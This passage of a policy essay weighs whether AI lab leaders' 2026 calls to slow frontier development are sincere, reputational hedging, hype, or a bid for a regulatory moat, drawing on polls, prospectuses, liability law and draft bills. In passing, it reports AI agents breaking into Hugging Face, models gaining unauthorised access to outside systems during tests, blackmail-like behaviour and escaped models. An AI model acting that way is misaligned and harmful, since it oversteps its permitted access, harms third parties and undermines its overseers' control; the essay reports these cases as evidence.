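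Coxon's resignation was harder to endorse. He was 27, worked on pretraining, and had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. On 8 September he left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he had not called it fake.

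In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that any company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He resigned after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes his warning a costly signal, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Within a day of the resignation, his post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him, which made it hard for the company to dismiss him as a crank. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

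Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. A resignation like this could worry him because his "Race to the Top" relies on recruits telling rivals what drew them to Anthropic. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on companies.

If a few job candidates can change a rival's behaviour by naming a practice they admired, a few who turn Anthropic down and mention Coxon could seriously harm the company. Every lab therefore has a motive to sound careful, whatever its leaders believe.

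Staff, however, are harder to impress than recruits and difficult to fool for long, because they can see whether training has slowed. A lab that wants to keep its staff content will need to show them something real, and embedded evaluators would serve that purpose even if the lab never slowed down.

### Voters and legislators

By September, politicians had begun to see AI as an issue that could win votes. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep Congress in session so they could act on the threat. The midterm elections were 51 days away when he wrote, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Sacks wrote more harshly that if the labs ignored his dare,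 their calls might be just "an election-season psyop".

The autumn polls show that opposing a slowdown would have been unpopular. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither, so a politician had ample opportunity to become the leading voice on the issue.

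Other polls found similar views. In a poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), half the voters thought AI was moving too fast. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

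These results all came out after 12 September, so they can't prove that public opinion drove the leaders to speak. Four famous executives agreeing that their own industry should slow down may have raised the numbers.

The leaders' message also poorly matched what angered many voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but counts more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. A limit on recursive self-improvement does little for someone who objects to a data centre near her house, so leaders trying mainly to please voters like her would have talked about electricity bills instead.

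Legislators are a more plausible target. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that were spending heavily to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. A company can still reassure legislators in public while it pays to replace them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, and the Democrats took control of Congress. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, so the labs have more reason than before to sound careful.

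### Courts

A public warning may protect a company against its investors while exposing it to almost everyone else.

Disclosing a risk in a prospectus makes it harder for investors to complain later that nobody told them. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. One risk is that Anthropic's models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business, which comes close to admitting that it has a financial interest in what people think of its chief executive.

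By contrast, people who sue for negligence after an AI system harms them generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. A chief executive who has published an essay about rogue agents will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. Jurors may already be inclined to reject that argument. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects them to treat unexpected behaviour by AI as foreseeable after the recent incidents.

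Promises create legal risks of their own. Corporate Compliance Insights warns businesses that claimants can cite "aspirational public statements" as evidence of the standard of care and argue that the company failed to meet a duty it set itself. The advice concerns companies' AI policies in general, but it fits a lab that has endorsed pacing and then rushed out a model. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI and note that lawyers will have a "historic paper trail."

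The warnings are less useful to anyone who wants to sue before a disaster. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubted that executives' talk of existential threats would let anyone sue now. A warning therefore creates little legal risk for a company until something goes wrong, which is when one using it as a hedge would be counting on it to help.

The prospectus also lets readers compare what Anthropic tells the public with what it tells investors. In September Amodei told the public that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI, and that labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company played down this danger when addressing investors, presented recursive self-improvement as its core business plan, and claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concludes that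 Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did.

A lab can fear a race and also fear losing it, so the two messages are compatible, although a company that changes its emphasis to suit its listeners looks like it is hedging. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic planned in October, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic would observe alone, which went a little further than Mowshowitz had expected.

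### The argument from timing

Critics can reasonably point out that the leaders called for a slowdown when they were under pressure, but the evidence of danger emerged at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic calls for AI development to slow or stop for a time | Statement |
| July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Evidence of danger |
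| 28 July | More than 1,100 lab employees publish their letter | Pressure |
| 29 July | Altman talks about a need to slow down | Statement |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Pressure |
| Days before 12 September | Members of Congress ask to stay in session | Pressure |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it | Statement |

Either danger or pressure alone would have led a leader to speak in September. The two causes are also hard to separate because the danger created much of the pressure. The agents' attack alarmed lab employees and members of Congress as well as Amodei.

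Anthropic's June call is some evidence against the simple explanation that pressure prompted these calls, since it came before the staff letter and Coxon's resignation. At about the same time, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* urged politicians to move faster. However, an election campaign was under way in June, so the company may already have been under pressure.

Timing is more revealing about the three men who replied, Musk, Altman and Hassabis. The danger did not change between ten in the morning and seven in the evening on 12 September, but a rival had spoken, so anyone who stayed silent would stand out. The three may have spoken to avoid that. They may equally have wanted a slowdown for months and needed somebody else to go first, as players in an assurance game often do.

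### Whether warning is a good hedge

A strong reply from the leaders' defenders is that a company protecting its reputation would not tell people its product might kill them. Newport's title shows that he took the candour of Anthropic's staff as a threat. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", The Times of Israel reported. Within a week, customers had filed an antitrust suit based on the leaders' statements. On 30 September, several senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's talk of risk had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

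This reply works much better for some of the leaders than for others. Amodei put a date on his forecast about the internet and mentioned incidents at his own company. Opponents can use both statements against him, and he will look foolish if nothing happens. Musk's three words contain almost nothing a lawyer could use, and they spread any blame across four companies. Hassabis's post was nearly as safe. Altman's pledge to admit evaluators puts him between Amodei and the other two.

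The warnings also have to be compared with silence, which had become risky for a leader's reputation by September. Once hundreds of named employees had signed a letter and a researcher had resigned in front of millions of people, a chief executive who said nothing would have looked either ignorant or indifferent. A vague warning may have been the least risky thing left to say.

A warning can protect a leader's reputation only if people survive the disaster to judge him. Hedging would therefore poorly explain a leader who warned only about human extinction. It fits better with warnings about smaller disasters, such as a huge cyberattack, after which there would still be voters and courts. Amodei's example of a hijacked internet is a disaster that people would survive and investigate.

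### How a hedger would behave next

If these calls are reputational hedging, lab leaders would keep their wording vague, since a figure or a date gives critics something to check. They would promise most to the people least able to see what their companies are doing. Their conditions for slowing down would never get easier to meet, and if one was close to being met, they would find another. They would stop talking about a slowdown once public attention moved elsewhere.

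Amodei has not behaved much like someone hedging his reputation so far. By September he had loosened the condition about China that he set at Davos. His November essay came nearly four weeks after the election and included a speed limit measured in days. Altman and Brockman also returned to the subject that month, though still without firm terms.

The lab leaders' continued calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence of sincerity than they appear, because the issue is still getting attention. A new Congress is about to consider AI legislation, so a leader who was only protecting his reputation would also keep making such calls. Sincerity will be easier to judge during a month with no new incident and no bill under debate, when a leader who repeats his offer or narrows its conditions has no audience to please.

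## The reading as hype

Critics who call the slowdown talk hype think it serves mainly to make AI look powerful and AI companies look valuable. They argue that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Investors and customers pay for power, so a warning helps sell both the shares and the product. A call to slow down is an especially impressive warning because it implies that the technology is improving faster than its makers can handle. If this is right, a lab leader can profit from the call without intending to slow down.

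Anthropic gave these critics a good example in June 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company confidentially filed on 1 June a draft prospectus for its share offering. Three days later its Anthropic Institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended keeping the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It also reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much a day as in 2024. An investor could take these figures as a warning or as a sales pitch. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

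### Where the argument comes from

The best-known name for this idea is "criti-hype", from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, used the term to complain about criticism that accepts promoters' wildest claims but responds with alarm instead of hope. He was writing almost two years before ChatGPT, about academics and journalists rather than the heads of AI labs. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", an exaggerated account of how well Meta's technology makes people buy things. Critics who warn the public about this supposed power repeat Zuckerberg's sales pitch for free.

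Vice's podcast with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, went further and said that the companies selling AI spread the alarm themselves.

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru came to a similar view through their criticism of language models. In their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they and two co-authors argued that these models produce fluent text from statistical patterns without understanding it. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, the same four accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted people to look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in *The AI Con* (2025), treating people who predict AI catastrophe and people who promote AI as believers in the same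 exaggerated story.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in January that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). If he is right, the leaders' forecasts are wrong, but that wouldn't explain why they make them. When LeCun did attack their motives, in 2023, he mostly accused them of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. He also has a commercial interest, having left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to these models.

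It isn't clear that any of the four has changed position since AI's advances in 2026. LeCun made his Davos remarks before the summer's incidents. Vinsel's later criticism, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, dates from 2024, when he was still urging researchers to study harms people already suffer instead of the latest hyped technology.

That advice assumes that the hyped technology isn't doing harm yet, which is no longer true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one reached somebody's personal information. LeCun could still be right about human-level intelligence, since a program can do a lot of damage without it. Bender and Gebru's worry about concentrated power is, if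 anything, more pressing now, but the claim that the dangers are imaginary has become very hard to defend.

### Two different accusations

The word "hype" covers two separate accusations, that the danger is smaller than the leaders say and that they exaggerate it for gain. Suppose a chief executive privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent but tells reporters 10 per cent because the higher figure makes his company sound important. If the true chance is 15 per cent, he has exaggerated his own estimate for gain and still understated the danger. A second executive who honestly says 10 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent has overstated the danger by mistake, not for gain.

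According to Nolan, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nobody can check that figure, or whether he privately believes a lower one. His shorter-term forecasts are easier to test. At Davos he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. By June Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but the company still needed engineers to direct it. He seems to have been roughly right about the direction but too bold about the timing, a mistake that either sincere enthusiasm or salesmanship could explain.

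Outsiders have confirmed at least one of the claims that sound most like advertising. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes an analysis by METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speedup to help from AI. METR accepts free use of the labs' models but no payment for its work.

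Karpf distinguishes the two accusations more clearly than most critics. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. As evidence, he points out that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

### Two share offerings

Altman did delay OpenAI's listing. The company had filed its own draft prospectus by June, as Parekh notes, but now expects to list in 2027. Delaying the sale of shares would be an odd choice if the September warnings were meant to excite investors. Altman does better than Amodei on Karpf's test, which is awkward for Karpf because he says he can't believe Altman means what he says.

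But OpenAI may not have given up much by delaying. A private company can keep its accounts to itself, and an offering a year later might raise more money. Outsiders can't tell how much the safety work Altman cited mattered to the decision compared with ordinary reasons for waiting.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, and the warnings didn't deter investors. Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They soon fell back to about $97, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion.

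Anthropic's growth would have attracted investors even if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

The prospectus is a better test, because Anthropic wrote it for investors, the people critics say the warnings are meant to impress. Its long list of risks is mainly legal protection, although it seems at first to support the critics by including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Mills notes, behaviour resembling blackmail. Some of the risks would also put a buyer off, such as the warning, quoted by Nolan, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

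Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to present a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If fear helped sell shares, its bankers would surely have encouraged more of it. The filing's lack of emphasis on risk is some of the best evidence against the hype reading, at least for hype aimed at investors.

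The condition Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, that rivals would have to slow down too, would have reassured anyone worried about lost sales. Mills adds that Anthropic said its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, which makes slowing down alone a commercial risk. Investors did get one notice that profit might not come first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its opening page that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

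### Why tell investors to expect less?

Saying that a product is dangerous may advertise it, but asking to slow its development tells investors to expect lower or later revenue. This is the main objection to the hype reading, and it is especially strong for Anthropic, because its price depends on growth. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times the company's annualised revenue in July. At the actual offer price, the multiple was about 23. If a slowdown delayed every dollar of future profit by a year, and investors discounted later profits by 10 per cent a year, Anthropic would be worth about 9 per cent less, or roughly $136 billion at the offer price.

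Anthropic also has little room for disappointing sales. Huxiu reports that the company made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter, earning $974 million on revenue of about $11.6 billion. If revenue had been 9 per cent lower and costs the same, it would have made a loss. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

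Amodei has described a slowdown that need not alarm shareholders. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes an interview from the day of the listing in which Amodei compared AI development to driving. He said the industry used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, but Anthropic might choose 90 and use the surplus to build models properly. Even that slower pace is 50 per cent faster than before, and investors also learn that the industry could go much faster.

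Critics also answer that an industry-wide slowdown could protect profit margins. Labs spend heavily on new models because their rivals do, and a new model soon makes the old ones hard to sell. If all the labs slowed down, each could spend less on research and sell its existing models for longer. The figures below are invented, with the cost of serving customers set at 40 per cent of revenue.

| | Revenue | Serving customers | Developing the next model | Profit |
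|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab races | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| One lab slows alone | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Every lab slows | 90 | 36 | 30 | 24 |

In this example, a greedy lab would refuse to slow down alone but welcome a joint slowdown, as the leaders have said they would. This result depends on the lab being able to cut its spending. If it has already signed contracts for all 50 of its development costs and has no other use for the spare computers, a joint slowdown leaves it with a profit of only 4, less than it would earn by racing. Anthropic could probably use spare computers to serve customers, since it has underestimated its computing needs before. Its margins were also improving without a slowdown. According to Huxiu, its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026.

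The argument about margins supports the suspicion that lab leaders are greedy, but it weakens the claim that their calls for a slowdown are hype. A leader who expects a joint slowdown to raise his profits wants one, so his offer to coordinate is genuine even if his concern for safety isn't.

### The morning of 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose early on the day of Amodei's second essay, reaching $98.85 according to Parekh, which could be read as a sign that investors like talk of slowing down.

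The shares had already gained about 10 per cent that week before the essay appeared. They had been below $83, and the 8 per cent rise to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50. The essay also contained several announcements, including a halt to general releases of new frontier models and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work, and OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the same day. Nobody can tell from one price which news investors were responding to, or whether the gain lasted until the close.

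Economists use an event study to separate the effect of news from everything else that moves a share. They first estimate how the share normally follows the market, using several months of earlier prices, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose that α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rose 2 per cent that morning. Anthropic would have been likely to rise 3 per cent anyway, leaving an abnormal return of 5 per cent. If its abnormal returns typically vary by 5 percentage points a day, about a third of ordinary days would bring a move at least that large in one direction or the other. By the usual standard, a move has to be about twice as large before economists treat it as more than noise.

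Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the essay, far too few to estimate α, β or the normal variation. A proper study would have to pool many announcements by several companies. Alphabet and SpaceX were already listed when Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing on a Saturday in September, so researchers could check how their shares moved the following Monday. The effect might be hard to detect, because Alphabet also sells advertising and SpaceX also launches rockets.

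Even if the share price showed a clear abnormal rise, we wouldn't know why. Investors may have heard that the models were alarmingly powerful, or they may have been relieved that Anthropic would wait only 14 days. Changes in analysts' revenue forecasts would be better evidence. If the warnings work as advertising, analysts should raise their forecasts afterwards, but if investors take the slowdown seriously, forecasts for the next year or two should fall.

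### What a promoter would say

A leader who warns of danger to sell a product will choose dangers that make it look good. A model that can break into a bank sounds powerful, but one that ignores instructions sounds defective to a company looking for a reliable assistant. Amodei's September essay doesn't fit this pattern well. Its main example was a swarm of agents that he called badly misaligned and not very capable, although they belonged to a competitor, which made the example less risky for him to use.

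If Altman's warnings are meant to promote OpenAI, we would also expect him to talk more about the danger as its share offering approaches and less once the shares are sold. We would expect him to dislike having evaluators inside the company, since they might report that the models are less impressive than he says.

The most useful evidence may come from the quarterly results Anthropic now has to publish. A promoter would keep talking about the slowdown in essays and interviews but leave it out of his revenue forecasts. If Amodei tells shareholders how much money they should expect to lose because of the slowdown, that will be very hard to call a sales pitch.

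## The reading as a bid for a regulatory moat

A lab leader who admits to shareholders that a slowdown will cost them money may still expect it to cost his competitors more. Critics who suspect this think lab leaders warn about AI to persuade legislators to create a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect established firms by burdening rivals and newcomers more. A leader with this motive may be right about the danger, and may really want everyone to slow down, provided his own company comes out ahead.

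### How rules can help the companies they restrict

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby for it, while millions of customers each lose a little and hardly notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline into the American market since the board's creation in 1938.

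Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules also attract sincere supporters. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers got their way because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. In the AI debate, safety groups correspond to the Baptists and critics cast the labs as the bootleggers, though a lab leader could easily be both.

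In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a firm can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost of serving each customer and $4 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices by $3 to recover most of this, and the leader raises its price by the same amount. If the leader keeps its customers, it earns $2 more from each. So the fact that Anthropic or OpenAI would have to obey its own proposals is not much evidence of public spirit.

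### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law requires testing, audits and reports that cost every AI developer $50 million a year, regardless of the developer's size. Now suppose legislators exempt any company with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
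| $100 million | 50% | 0 |

Without the exemption, the law barely affects the giant and probably puts the small firm out of business. The exemption gives the small firm a slight advantage instead. The company in the middle row then has the most to complain about, because it has just outgrown the exemption and is the most likely to become a serious competitor.

Legislators can instead set the threshold by how much computing a developer uses to train its model. A small firm that builds on other people's models then pays nothing, but a start-up with little revenue and rich investors pays the full $50 million as soon as it trains a frontier model. California's SB 53 (2025) combines the two tests by covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A law like that gives big labs very little protection from small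 ones, so the thresholds are the first thing to check in a law suspected of creating a moat.

### Freezing the ranking

A slowdown can protect the leading lab even if compliance costs nothing. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and a follower's scores 90. The follower gains 5 points a month and the leader gains 4, because copying is easier than discovering.

| Rule | Leader after ten months | Follower after ten months | Gap |
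|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Nobody may gain more than 2 points a month | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Nobody may pass 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

A limit on the rate of progress preserves the leading lab's advantage for as long as the limit lasts, but a ceiling on capabilities eliminates that advantage, because the leading lab has to stop and the follower catches up after four months.

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace frontier AI development: limiting the computing that labs use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds, which work more like the ceiling. That counts against the moat reading, though less so if the leading lab also has the best safety team. That lab would satisfy the regulator first, and for a while the ceiling would hold back only its rivals.

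### The accusers' case

Karpf makes the accusation without calling Amodei a liar. He thinks Amodei's plan amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and that the company will revise any that gets in its way. For example, Amodei wants governments to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would have little new to pay for, while its rivals would have to catch up. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that the industry will never demand harsh penalties for itself. He would make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce this strictly enough that the fear of ruinous fines slows them down.

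Karpf is right that nobody should let an industry write its own rules. But a good rule could also create the advantage he describes, since a law against dumping waste favours the factory that already treats its waste. The advantage over Anthropic's main rivals would also be small. If Anthropic already spent $200 million a year on testing and Meta spent $50 million, a law requiring $200 million would cost Meta another $150 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic could gain more from a requirement that took its rivals a long time to meet.

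David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for longer. In October 2025, while he was still at the White House, he said it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This September he dared the labs to slow down on their own and objected to any approval process that would supersede product liability. Under such a process, a company with an approved model could tell a court that the government had found it safe, while a newcomer waited for its own approval. Constantin noted that Europe was already relying on liability. From 9 December, European law treats standalone software as a product and holds its maker strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove carelessness.

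*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress share the suspicion. It also quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

The strongest complaint comes from people who publish or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and that developers protect their weights from theft. A developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded or guard a file that it gives away, so these rules could amount to a ban on open-weight models above the threshold. Exempting small companies wouldn't solve the problem, because many of them build on large open models and would have to buy from the big labs instead. Yann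 LeCun has accused the labs of wanting this outcome.

Nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are released. This is why the rules are so hard on open weights, but it also makes an open model more dangerous if it can help someone build a biological weapon. The defenders of open models have interests of their own, too. Parekh describes Amodei and Jensen Huang as having been on opposite sides of this question all year, and Huang's company sells chips to the people who run such models.

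### Licences and state laws

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI projects above a capability threshold and could revoke those licences. No lab leader has publicly asked for anything closer to a regulatory moat, although OpenAI said the same month that smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be exempt. Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

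This reversal is hard to explain as a bid for a regulatory moat, because OpenAI was bigger and richer in 2025, so it had more to protect and could more easily have afforded a licensing system. Washington had turned against regulation in the meantime, and Altman's testimony changed with it, which looks more like reputational hedging.

The labs' positions on state laws are also hard to explain as moat-building. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have been sued for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though critics called it a gift to the big labs. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got some of the changes it wanted, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed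 its costs. Musk supported the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and instead asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass it, but that account is generous to Anthropic. In June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark publicly complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to use regulation to get rid of smaller companies would be unlikely to raise that second objection. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when the governor signed a narrower version that December.

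According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. If these companies are trying to build a regulatory moat together, they haven't agreed on which rules should form it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly behaved like ordinary companies that want to avoid expensive rules.

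### Standards bodies

Hassabis's industry-funded standards body is closer to Stigler's examples. It would design and run tests in areas relevant to national security. Huamani quotes him as saying that the industry should pay because the body would need money to "attract world-class technical talent" and buy computing on a large scale. Government agencies do have trouble paying for these, but industry funding would mean that the labs pay the people who decide which models pass. The stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis based his proposal answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and his version would need similar oversight to be trustworthy.

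If competitors reviewed one another's models before release, as Musk has suggested, they would have an incentive to report faults in a promising newcomer's model even if it had none.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

The best evidence about what Anthropic wants from Congress is a draft bill that the company had been circulating confidentially to lawmakers. Politico printed the draft on 16 October.

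Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court.

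Hashim (2026) made further criticisms of the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer and its users. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic says it helped to pass. Hashim praised its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

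This was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in public, and a company that asks for more in essays than in its lobbying deserves suspicion. In June he had compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted the government to block any model that failed high safety standards, and to authorise and inspect any private organisations that did the testing.

Still, the draft would have made a poor moat, because a moat needs rules that are expensive to satisfy. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price, and a newcomer could buy a cheap audit as easily as Anthropic could. The draft would mainly have protected AI companies in general from regulators and state governments. That is capture in Stigler's sense, but it would not have kept anyone out of the market. Hashim saw the draft as self-defense by a company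 that the executive branch had targeted.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted within days that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay went far beyond revising that wording. Parekh summarises what Amodei's five principles would require.

1. Labs would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
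2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, or stop a training run inside the company.
3. Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as the lab describes them.
4. Labs would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency would enforce the capability thresholds.

Parekh thinks the power to stop training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to a licence to train. Stigler's airline example is a reason to worry about that. But Amodei also rejected two things that an established company would want from a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas". He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not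 protect a company from lawsuits, and that new rules should not weaken existing liability. This answers Sacks's objection almost exactly.

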